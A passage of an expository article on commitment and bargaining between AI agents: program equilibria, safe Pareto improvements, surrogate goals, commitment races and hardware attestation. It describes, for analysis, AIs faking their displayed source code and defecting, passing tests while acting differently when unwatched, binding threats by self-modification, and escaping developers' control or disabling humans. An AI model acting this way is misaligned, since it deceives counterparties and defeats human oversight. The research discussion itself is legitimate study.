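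The alphabetical search would take too long to run. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10<sup>20</sup> strings of length ten alone, and checking a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years. Software for finding proofs is much more selective, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for it too. Without running the searches, Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs would do. A computer checked the proofs, which fill about 159,000 lines, mostly written by language models.

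### Which outcomes commitments can support

FairBot makes one good outcome stable in one game. In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result for two-player games. It is a folk theorem, meaning a result that shows a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In their model, a commitment is a rule that takes the other player's rule as input and returns an action. Players may also decline to commit.

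Clifton draws on the theorem for the case of efficient outcomes, those that nobody can improve for one player without making another worse off. Commitments can support any efficient outcome that gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone. This requires four things:

- The players know each other's payoffs.
- Each can make its commitment depend on the other's.
- The commitments are readable and binding.
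- The players can randomize jointly, for example by tossing a coin that both can see.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. Suppose A and B want an arrangement in which both cooperate with probability 0.75 and A alone defects with probability 0.25. A then expects 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25, and B expects 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. B would prefer that both always cooperate, but 1.5 is still more than the guaranteed 1.

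The players can draw the lot themselves, without an outside party. Each puts a random number from 1 to 4 into its program before submitting it. The programs add the two numbers, and A alone defects if the sum is divisible by 4. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't influence the odds. Each program also defects if the other doesn't follow the procedure, so a player who cheats gets at most 1.

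This also solves the problem Powell identified with lotteries, that the loser has no reason to accept the result. Here the loser's program already binds them to accept it, and nobody can withdraw the program after the draw.

### Disclosing secrets to a party that is bound

The folk theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. In practice they often don't, which is a large part of Fearon's explanation of war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the theorem to players with private information by adding a device that lets a player reveal what it knows only if the other player has made a suitable commitment.

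In the previous section's example, A bound itself to demand only 69 if B proved that its cost of fighting was low. B still had reason to withhold the proof if it would also expose a weakness that A could exploit.

With conditional disclosure, B's program first reads A's and reveals the information only if A's program is bound to demand no more than 69 and never to exploit the weakness. A then gets 69 and B gets 31, compared with 50 and 30 from war.

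Conditional disclosure matters when players can't prove their strength without revealing something else. Clifton's example is a country that can't show how strong it is without revealing a secret military technology. AI agents might keep such secrets by making copies of themselves, letting the copies inspect each other, and having them report back only what the bargain requires. Players who can prove their strength without revealing anything else don't need this protection. The strongest will disclose, and others may follow because silence makes them look weak.

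DiGiovanni and Clifton give conditions under which the outcome is efficient even given everything the players privately know. They also show how programs could carry out the scheme in an equilibrium where no player can gain more than a small amount by switching. Clifton concludes that agents able to make these commitments and disclosures always have an efficient equilibrium available, so if agents don't disclose, it must be because disclosure isn't feasible.

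Mutual readability can support cooperation only if agents can read each other in practice. Clifton suggests that an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that others could learn it only by running computationally demanding simulations. They may also be unable to verify what the agent discloses.

### Why a good equilibrium may not be enough

All these theorems show that good equilibria exist, but they don't rule out bad ones. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can get a payoff of at most 1, whatever program it submits. So two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, just as mutual defection was in the original game.

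This equilibrium looks fragile. A player who switches from always defecting to FairBot loses nothing against a program that always defects, and gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 against another FairBot. Clifton finds it implausible that agents able to make conditional commitments would rule out cooperation. To do so, they would have to fear meeting a program that punishes FairBot more harshly than it punishes constant defection.

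A simulation by Duclaux and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took eight programs, including FairBot, the lenient program, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and worked out how each plays against every other. They then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those with higher payoffs become more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs that each defect against only one particular program, 97.5 percent still ended in full cooperation. However, successful programs have time to spread in a population, which they don't when two players submit one program each.

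There may also be many efficient equilibria. In the first section's bargaining example, where war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, commitments could support any split that gives A between 50 and 70. The theorems don't determine which split the players will choose, and the players may make incompatible commitments as each tries to get the split it prefers.

The assumption of full readability is even further from practice. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that a trained neural network consists of many numbers that other agents can't interpret. They instead have language models write strategies as ordinary code and interpret each other's code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, a 2025 paper on commitment games, suggests that revealing source code will seldom be practical. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that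 an agent might change its code after the inspection, so the other side also needs proof that the code it read is the code that runs.

No general method can determine what every program will do, even when the code is perfectly readable, so FairBot will sometimes defect against a program that would have cooperated. One difficult case is a program that cooperates only because a search for a proof fails. To predict its action, FairBot must prove that the search fails, which can take a longer proof than the search allows.

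### When programs can only partly read each other

Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial readability. They used the same eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone, and −1 for cooperating alone. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives probabilities for which of the eight programs it faces, with more weight on those that resemble the real opponent. Resemblance means acting alike against the same opponents in one version and having similar code in the other.

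The experiment varied transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. It runs from 0, where the signal contains no information, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. A program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least a 0.8 probability that its opponent is one of the programs it would cooperate with.

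For every combination, Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria and simulated populations as before. They found a sharp threshold. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

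| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest transparency with full cooperation, signals based on behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Lowest transparency with full cooperation, signals based on code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. Above them, mutual defection remained an equilibrium, but no simulated population ended there. The last column follows from the design, because without full transparency there is always some chance that the other program is the one that always defects, so a FairBot that demands certainty never cooperates. Of the eight programs, only the unconditional cooperator still cooperates, and a player who meets it gains by defecting.

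The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other settings, because they depend on eight simple programs and one set of payoffs. They also depend on an unproved assumption about FairBot. In two of its pairings, FairBot can cooperate only if it can prove, within its length limit, that one of its own searches fails. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists, and the main results assume that none does. If one does, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

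A more general theorem in the same paper applies when the signal reveals so little that each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes a different action. In that case, as long as players don't choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An agent might know which company built its counterpart and which model it runs on, and still be in this position if a cooperative version and a treacherous one look alike. Testing beforehand helps only if the counterpart can't tell the tests from the real encounter, since otherwise it could cooperate in every test and defect in the real encounter.

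## The case that the power to commit creates new conflicts

Agents that can read each other's programs and bind themselves may still fail to reach the good equilibria available to them. Clifton argues that capability alone will therefore not keep advanced agents out of wasteful conflict. Better ways of making and checking commitments would remove some of the causes of conflict that Fearon identified, but would leave others in place and could make one worse.

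Clifton sorts the causes of conflict by whether the agents correctly anticipate each other's strategies. If they do, conflict can arise only from one of Fearon's three causes (secrets, no way to make a binding deal, or a prize that the agents can neither divide nor draw lots for) or from settling into a worse equilibrium than they could have reached, as when two hunters each chase hares although they would do better hunting a stag together.

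If the agents misjudge each other, two more things can happen. They may miscoordinate, each trying for a different good outcome. Or an agent may fear programs that punish cooperation, as the previous section mentioned. Clifton argues informally that, apart from a few far-fetched cases, the list is complete for agents that maximize expected utility.

Fearon's list doesn't include miscoordination because he assumed that rational states would find an efficient equilibrium if there was one. Rationality in Clifton's sense requires only that an agent choose the best response to what it believes about the other agent, and that belief can be wrong.

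### Incompatible demands

Suppose two agents have 100 to divide. Each must bind itself to demand either 40 or 60 before learning the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

An agent that demands 40 is sure to get it. If it thinks the other will demand 40 with probability 0.7, then demanding 60 is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 on average, so it demands 60. If the other agent reasons in the same way, the demands add up to 120 and both lose everything. This happens whenever each agent thinks the probability that the other will demand 40 is above two-thirds. Neither agent is hiding anything about its strength or wants to break its word. Because their commitments are fully binding, they can't back out when they discover the clash.

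Letting the agents read each other's programs doesn't solve this. Suppose a stubborn program always demands 60, and a flexible program demands 40 against the stubborn one and 60 against any other. A thinks B will submit the flexible program with probability 0.7 and the stubborn one otherwise. If A submits the stubborn program, it gets 60 against the flexible program and nothing against the stubborn one, or 42 on average. Any other program would get A at most 40. So A submits the stubborn program, and B may do the same for the same reason, in which case both get nothing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a similar example in which two AI assistants each insist on their own principal's favourite time for a meeting, and the meeting never happens.

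The clash depends on neither agent seeing the other's commitment in time, which could easily happen even between very transparent agents. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verifying a lock takes a while, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's lock. An agent could promise to lower its demand if they clash, but a rival that knows about this promise has a strong incentive to demand 60 percent.

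### Making a clash less costly

One remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, reduces the damage when demands clash without changing the demands themselves. It is a change in how agents play a game that leaves no party worse off than under the original play, whatever that play was. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

It is attractive because the agents don't have to agree on what would have happened without it, as they often must for an ordinary compromise. In chicken, for example, if each driver is confident that the other will swerve, both expect to do worse by tossing a coin to decide who swerves.

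Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a version of chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0. Acting alone, the second driver would never concede, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. But the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, and the drivers can share it if they can commit to payments.

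So the drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and reveal them at the same time. They bind themselves beforehand to act and pay according to the slips.

| On the slips | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9 each | −2 each | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| One "dare", one "swerve" | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 | The second driver concedes and they share the 8 |
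| Both "swerve" | 3 each | 4 each | The second driver concedes and they share the 8 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. A change of this form doesn't affect which gambles are worth taking. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the other driver is more than five-sixths likely to swerve. The drivers should therefore write on the slips whatever they would have done on the road, and neither ends up worse off.

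The weak point is the word "should". *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a 2025 paper on the same idea, assumes that agents play two games with the same structure in corresponding ways, once nobody has an obviously bad option left. This is plausible for agents that care only about payoffs, but a driver who dares out of pride might behave differently with a slip of paper.

The method also works only if there is some surplus to share. Without the option of conceding, every outcome of this game except a crash has the same total of 6, so payments alone can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside bettor. The drivers bind themselves never to crash. If both write "dare", they play an outcome with a total of 6 and pay the bettor 24, which leaves each of them at −9, as if they had crashed. The bettor buys the right to this payment in advance. If the bettor thinks each driver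 will write "dare" with probability 1/6, the chance that both do is 1/36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds, which the drivers split. The bettor must have no influence on the drivers, and the drivers must not learn the price until they have played, because they could infer something about each other's plans from it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements were more common and larger with payments between the players than with earlier methods. But a game often has several possible improvements, and payments tended to make it harder to agree on one, because each player can then ask for more of the gain.

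### How a fallback changes the first demand

Clifton suggests agents could commit in layers. If their demands clash, they would move to another bargaining process, and if that fails, to a third. DiGiovanni and colleagues turned this idea into programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default demand and a set of outcomes it would accept if the defaults clash. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap, and otherwise the defaults stand.

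Under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent does at least as well in expectation with a program that guarantees a minimum payoff, provided the other side's program does the same. The minimum is the agent's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the 40-or-60 game, every efficient outcome gives an agent 40 or 60, so two agents that both demanded 60 would each fall back to at least 40.

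This guarantee can be worthless. If the agents could divide the 100 in any way, the efficient outcomes would include one where A gets everything and one where B does. Each agent's guaranteed minimum would then be 0, the same as after a clash. In general, the fallback leaves an agent no worse off than if it had given in completely. That helps a lot if the alternative is a war worse for both than surrender, but not otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can remain stuck at the minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

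More seriously, agents may raise their demands because they know about the fallback. With 40 guaranteed after a clash, demanding 60 is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54, compared with 42 before, and it is never worse than demanding 40. Both agents will now demand 60 even if they are certain to clash, and they will get 80 between them. If the risk of getting nothing had made one of them ask for 40, they would have shared the full 100. So the improvement is safe only if the agents make the same demands they would have made without it.

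DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published programs offer the fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, and plans to revise them. An agent could offer it only to a counterpart whose demand doesn't depend on whether the agent takes part in the scheme. To check this, the agent must verify what the counterpart would have done in a situation that never arose. Even a counterpart that passes this check may have demanded 60 because it hoped for a fallback, when it would have demanded 50 if it had known there would be none. Researchers disagree about whether agents need protection against this too.

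The published results also assume that the agents choose their programs independently. An agent has different incentives when it can commit first and let the other find out. DiGiovanni reports that the main argument seems to survive without the independence assumption, but that work is unpublished.

### Racing to commit first

An agent that has visibly bound itself to demand 60 leaves its rival a choice between 40 and nothing. Each would rather be the one that commits, so they may race to bind themselves first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that such a race could lead AI systems to make disastrous commitments.

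Kokotajlo calls agents both bullies and cowards if they judge every action only by its expected consequences. The argument is that they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They will also give in to credible threats themselves, even if this rewards bad behaviour, unless they expect the reward to attract more threats.

Which agent counts as first in this race depends on what each one knows. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, so the knowledge puts it at a disadvantage. An agent can avoid this by committing before it knows what its rival has done, because nothing it learns afterward can change its course. The agents would do better collectively if they learned about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

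Greater intelligence does not necessarily help an agent bargain. Suppose an agent can predict perfectly that a simpler rival will demand 60 out of 100 whatever happens. Its best response is to ask for 40, so the simpler agent gets the larger share. The more intelligent agent can avoid this by committing to a demand before it predicts its rival's, but then it has to choose that commitment without using its predictive ability. A system might also make such a commitment early in its development and leave a much more capable successor bound by it.

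Such commitments can be dangerous even if their makers only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each bind themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. Even reasonable definitions can clash. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, B can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which here is two-thirds, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. If A treats any offer below 66.7 as bullying and B treats any demand above 50 as bullying, they will fight.

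One objection is that an AI hasty enough to accept the argument "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other bad arguments, and so would never become powerful enough to matter. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. The objection seems weak, because committing early isn't a reasoning mistake if the rival really will give way. Still, Kokotajlo's argument is about idealized agents, and Kokotajlo describes its claims as weakly held.

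### A rule for agents with different standards of fairness

An agent gains by committing first only if the other side then gives in. If an agent is known to refuse unfair terms, nobody gains by committing early to demand them. But an agent that always refuses will fight everyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a compromise in which the agent sometimes accepts unfair terms, but refuses them just often enough that the other side gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share.

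In the example above, B thinks A should get 50, and A demands 66.7. If B accepts with probability 0.74, A can expect about 49, slightly less than it would have got by asking for 50, so A has no reason to exaggerate what it considers fair. If A makes the demand because it sincerely holds a different standard, B can expect about 25, and together they lose about a quarter of the total on average instead of all of it.

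Clifton notes that agents following Yudkowsky's rule can still behave inefficiently while avoiding catastrophe. Whether they avoid it depends on what a refusal leads to. A one-in-four chance of refusal is tolerable in a dispute over a price, but not when refusal means war. In that case, the agents would need a way to make refusal less destructive, such as giving up part of the prize.

The rule also works only if A knows about it before deciding what to demand, and believes that B will follow it even when refusing hurts B. If A has already bound itself to a demand because it expected B to give in, learning about the rule can't change that demand. The rule therefore weakens the incentive to race against agents known to follow it, but can't prevent a clash between agents that commit before they know anything about each other.

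### Threats and partial credibility

Many threats fail because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat would have been far more alarming if she could have bound herself to it. An AI might be able to bind itself by changing its own code.

Kokotajlo argues that damaging threats, which are fairly rare in human society today, may not be as rare among AIs. People are held back by the risk of retaliation and by concern for their reputation, and both restraints could be weaker for AIs. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against, and an AI may see little point in building a reputation for toughness if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents. Brutal threats and destructive fights do occur among people who live without effective government.

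If every threat were perfectly credible, though, victims would always give in when the harm was greater than the concession, and nobody would have to carry out a threat. Clifton points out that a partial increase in credibility can be worse than either extreme. Suppose a threatener demands something worth 10 and would lose 5 by carrying out its threat. It has a commitment device that works with a known probability. If a victim refuses, the threatener carries out the threat only if the device has worked. If the threat were carried out, 70 percent of victims would lose 40 each and the other 30 percent would lose 12 each. Victims give in if their expected loss from refusing is more than 10.

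| Probability that the device works | Who gives in | Threatener's expected gain from a threat | Expected damage from threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nobody | −1, so it makes no threat | 0 |
| 0.5 | The 70 percent with more to lose | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| 1 | Everybody | 10 | 0 |

With a device that works half the time, enough victims give in to make threats profitable, but 30 percent refuse, and half of those suffer the threatened harm. A perfect device prevents this harm, but each victim hands over 10 and is still worse off than if nobody had threatened them. These numbers show only that losses can rise with credibility. Clifton's evidence that losses would also rise in more realistic models is unpublished work by the same research group, so it is hard to say how common the problem would be.

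Potential victims could bind themselves never to give in to threats. This deters threateners who learn of it before binding themselves, but it starts another race to commit first, because a threatener who is already bound will carry out the threat.

### Deflecting threats onto something harmless

A surrogate goal is meant to protect the victim without making the threatener worse off. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017.

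Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate surrogate goals with an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes such decisions for him, and he gives it the surrogate goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

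Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. If she thinks it cares less about the money than about the adverts, she will go back to threatening to run adverts. If it cares equally about both, she has no reason to prefer either threat, so some versions of the proposal make the agent care slightly more about the surrogate (here, the burned money).

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They wanted a modified model to give in to threats to burn money as often as the original model gave in to ordinary threats. One method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt, and another was to train the model on suitable answers. A third used three separate steps: the model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to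 burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. A fourth added special training for the rewriting step. Separating the steps matters because a model that can detect that a threat is harmless has less reason to give in, and Alice then has less reason to use that threat.

Training and the three-step method matched the original behaviour closely, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Training changed them by about 9 percentage points.

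These results show that developers can build the required behaviour into a language model, at least in simple cases. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were several generations old by 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. Some tended to refuse every threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to write special instructions to produce sensible behaviour that could be copied. The experiment also had no one in Alice's role, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

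Bob may also become bolder once he knows he is protected. DiGiovanni suggests giving the agent its surrogate goal before anyone makes other bargaining commitments. The agent that sets the demands will then care about the threats those demands may provoke.

This makes timing important, and developers could miss the chance by accident. For example, they might sensibly forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes a way to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's informal impression in April 2026 was that models were still mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

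### Agents that lose little by fighting

These remedies all work only if there is an outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. In the first section's example, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and both preferred any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70 of the 100. Now suppose both are spiteful, and each subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. War is then worth 50 − 15 = 35 to A. A settlement that gives A 50 is worth only 50 − 25 = 25 to it, so A will accept no less than 56.7. By the same reasoning, B will give A no more than 63.3. The range of acceptable settlements shrinks from 20 to less than 7. If each subtracted all of the other's payoff, only one settlement would be left, and both sides would be indifferent between it and war.

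Clifton describes how milder forms of spite could arise. Developers might select the agents that perform best relative to their opponents. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its opponent lose 2 improves its relative score, so this kind of training can reward spite. An AI might also learn from human behaviour without correcting for biases that make people quarrel more than they would want to on reflection.

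An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents that prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Clifton cites a simple evolutionary model of bargaining by Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, in which a minority of unforgiving agents can survive if being more rational carries a penalty.

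Clifton mainly suggests finding and removing the training conditions that produce these preferences, provided this doesn't make the agents less competitive. The remedies for threats are a poor substitute. A spiteful Alice would rather pay for adverts than burn the same amount of money, because the adverts hurt Bob. To deflect her threat, Bob's agent would have to care more about the burned money than about the adverts, by enough to make up for the pleasure she takes in harming him.

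## The case that commitments need outside verification and enforcement

Surrogate goals, fallback demands and mutually readable programs all depend on agents knowing what the others have bound themselves to do. Sceptics doubt that powerful agents could establish this among themselves, because they think an agent's word binds it only if others can check what the agent is and punish it for a breach. People rely on courts, banks and inspectors for much of this checking and enforcement, but powerful AI agents may have nobody who could do it for them.

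Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a future in which several AI systems hold power, none can dominate the rest, and no outside authority can enforce laws against all of them. These systems would be in much the same position as states. Even if they never fought, they might keep spending resources on arms races and miss out on trade because they couldn't rely on each other's promises.

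### Why very capable agents may be poor at committing

Leskelä looks for a commitment method that works for many kinds of agreement, does not depend on one particular AI design, and uses fewer resources than the resulting cooperation gains. None of the methods in the analysis clearly meets all three conditions.

Leskelä thinks very powerful AI systems may well be opaque, like today's trained networks, whereas early writers on AI safety often imagined compact minds whose goals an equally intelligent agent could read. People are hard to read too, but they share an evolutionary history and have adapted to judging each other. Two AIs trained by different developers using different methods may lack those advantages, so they could be worse than people at showing each other that they are honest, even if each is far more capable than any person.

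Such AIs might later rebuild themselves in a more readable form, because agents that others trust get better deals. But inspecting a rebuilt agent would not reveal what it did before the rebuild, such as leaving a program elsewhere to act for it.

Reputation helps less as the stakes rise. Suppose an honest deal is worth 2 to an agent, while cheating is worth 10 but ends all later deals. With twenty deals ahead, honesty is worth 40, so the agent keeps its word. If it later gets a chance to eliminate its rivals and gain 100, they can infer little from its clean record, because an agent that had always planned to cheat at that point would have the same record. But if rivals gave such records no weight, dishonest agents would stop building them, and a clean record would again be evidence of honesty.

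An agent can also set up a device that is simple enough for others to understand without trusting its maker. Leskelä's example is a nuclear control system that sensors alone could trigger. Such devices can't represent complicated agreements, and they may respond to events their builders didn't foresee. Unusual weather has already contributed to nuclear weapons nearly being launched by mistake.

One reassuring conclusion from Leskelä is that AIs may find promises easier to make credible than threats if they need resource-intensive joint procedures to verify commitments. Many ways of proving an intention need the other party's help, and the target of a threat has no reason to provide it. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that binds him to kill his hostages. Simple automatic devices are the exception, since they suit destructive threats well.

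### Bargaining between people and AIs

The same lack of trust could affect conflict between people and AIs. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2024) applies Fearon's model to AIs that have roughly human-level power and whose goals conflict with humanity's.

Suppose the two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of 100, and war would destroy a fifth of it. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A wants at least 56 and B wants at least 48. Those demands total 104, so no deal is possible. With this much destruction, a settlement is ruled out whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than 25 percentage points.

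Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory. AIs can also behave unexpectedly in new situations, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from.

This would do less harm if both sides made the same mistakes, but Goldstein thinks they would analyse the evidence differently. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so treat their own victory as certain.

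The balance of power could also change quickly, because AIs may improve with more data and computing power, gain some abilities suddenly, and help build better AIs. As in Powell's model, the side that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can.

Some compromises would themselves shift power between people and AI. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and one that people allow to improve itself, even within limits, becomes stronger.

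Goldstein's third concern is that a war might escalate because the two sides lack focal points, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to respect. Goldstein models the choice as a stag hunt, with these payoffs for each side:

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Limiting the war is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. In human wars, coastlines, national borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons help create that expectation, because both sides recognize them and have something to lose by crossing them. But AIs may have no cities or civilians to protect, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

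This seems the weakest of the three arguments, because the two sides could agree on new limits if they could talk. Goldstein suggests publishing a list that equates each human city with a cluster of computers, or giving AIs their own territory. Two AIs might also find natural limits more easily, since both would have data centres to protect.

Shifting power is harder to deal with. It could upset a bargain between two AIs as easily as one between AIs and people. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, but each side would need to know that the other was keeping to the cap.

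Enforcement is missing too. The legal scholar Peter Salib, interviewed in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), describes the relationship between humans and AIs under present law as a Prisoner's Dilemma. An AI that tries to escape its developers' control expects people to turn it off once they find out, so it may do best to disable them first. People who foresee this have the same reason to act forcefully against the AI.

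Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights so that humans and AIs would both lose valuable trade if they fought. Courts could then enforce agreements between them, as long as neither side became strong enough to ignore the courts.

### Is the program on display the one that will act?

In *Proof of Collusion*, an online discussion, a participant called Nisan describes a simple fraud. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if the other side cooperates, and presents it as its own source code. The other side reads the program and cooperates, and the AI defects. Every proof about the program may have been correct, but the program did not control what the AI did.

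Besides knowing what the displayed program would do, the other side must therefore establish that this program is the one running and that nobody will alter or replace it. The other side also needs to confirm that the program controls whatever is at stake and that no hidden copy can act against the deal.

An AI could let its counterpart copy its weights, the numbers that determine how its network behaves. The counterpart could run the copy in invented situations, including some in which betrayal would benefit the AI. These tests give evidence about the copied network, as long as it can't tell that it is being tested. They don't show that the same network will be the one acting later, or that no modified version is stored offline. Sharing the weights is also risky for the AI, because the counterpart can search a working copy for weaknesses.

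Leskelä doubts that even a much more capable mind could reliably read intentions from a complex network. No person could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and researchers still can't explain most of what happens in a worm with only 302 neurons. The comparison with AI may be too pessimistic, because anyone who has an AI's weights can run the network, while researchers have a map of the worm's connections but apparently not their strengths.

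Attaching equipment to the AI's processor and reading its memory directly would make substitution harder. But the machine's owner might tamper with the equipment or change the memory after the inspection.

Another approach is to check the answers as they arrive. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, a protocol that turns a language model's internal states into a signal that outsiders can use to identify the model. This helps detect when a company sells access to one model but secretly uses another. However, identifying the model doesn't show what it will decide next.

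### What hardware can prove

The most developed answer is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used it to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The procedure has four steps:

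1. When the program loads, the protected environment computes a short fingerprint of its code.
2. The program receives a request, runs the agent through the filter and produces an answer.
3. The environment signs a document containing the code's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the request and answer.
4. The user checks the signature, computes the fingerprint of the published code, and compares both fingerprints with those in the document.

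Jin and colleagues changed the filter's code in 10 runs, the signed document in 100 and the answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. The protected version took about a third longer to respond on average, and its server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one. But *Conditional Recall* cites tests on Nvidia chips in which protecting a whole model slowed it down by at most 7 percent.

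A valid proof shows that the filter ran, but the filter may still fail. The one Jin and colleagues used found only 54 percent of the unsafe examples. Its code also had to be public, so a dishonest developer could look for ways around it. The developer's private agent was not part of the fingerprint, and the language model ran on an outside company's servers.

Other systems attest more of the agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes hardware that attests the model's weights and the software around them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports on a design in which agents include such evidence in their messages, so others can check their full configuration before working with them. Another design adds a shared ledger that records what each agent did and lets contracts withdraw an agent's permissions. According to *AI Identity*, a system called CrossGuard lets protected environments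 on Intel and AMD chips verify each other.

With these tools, an agent could show which network is running, and that would solve much of Nisan's problem. It would still have to show that the network will act as promised. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, likewise notes that attestation of ordinary software identifies the code that was loaded but does not show that the code is correct. Attesting one machine also does not rule out copies on others.

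Attestation can also support a promise to forget. Someone selling a secret can't let a buyer examine it first, because the buyer would no longer need to pay. *Conditional Recall* suggests letting an AI examine the secret inside protected hardware that deletes what the AI learned if there is no sale. This could help rivals who must reveal a weakness to bargain, although the hardware must also prevent the other side from keeping a copy.

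All this evidence depends on the hardware being sound. Users of AMD's system have to trust the company's manufacturing, software and handling of the signing keys. They also have to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the chip physically, which is a serious weakness if the machine belongs to the rival whose promise is in doubt.
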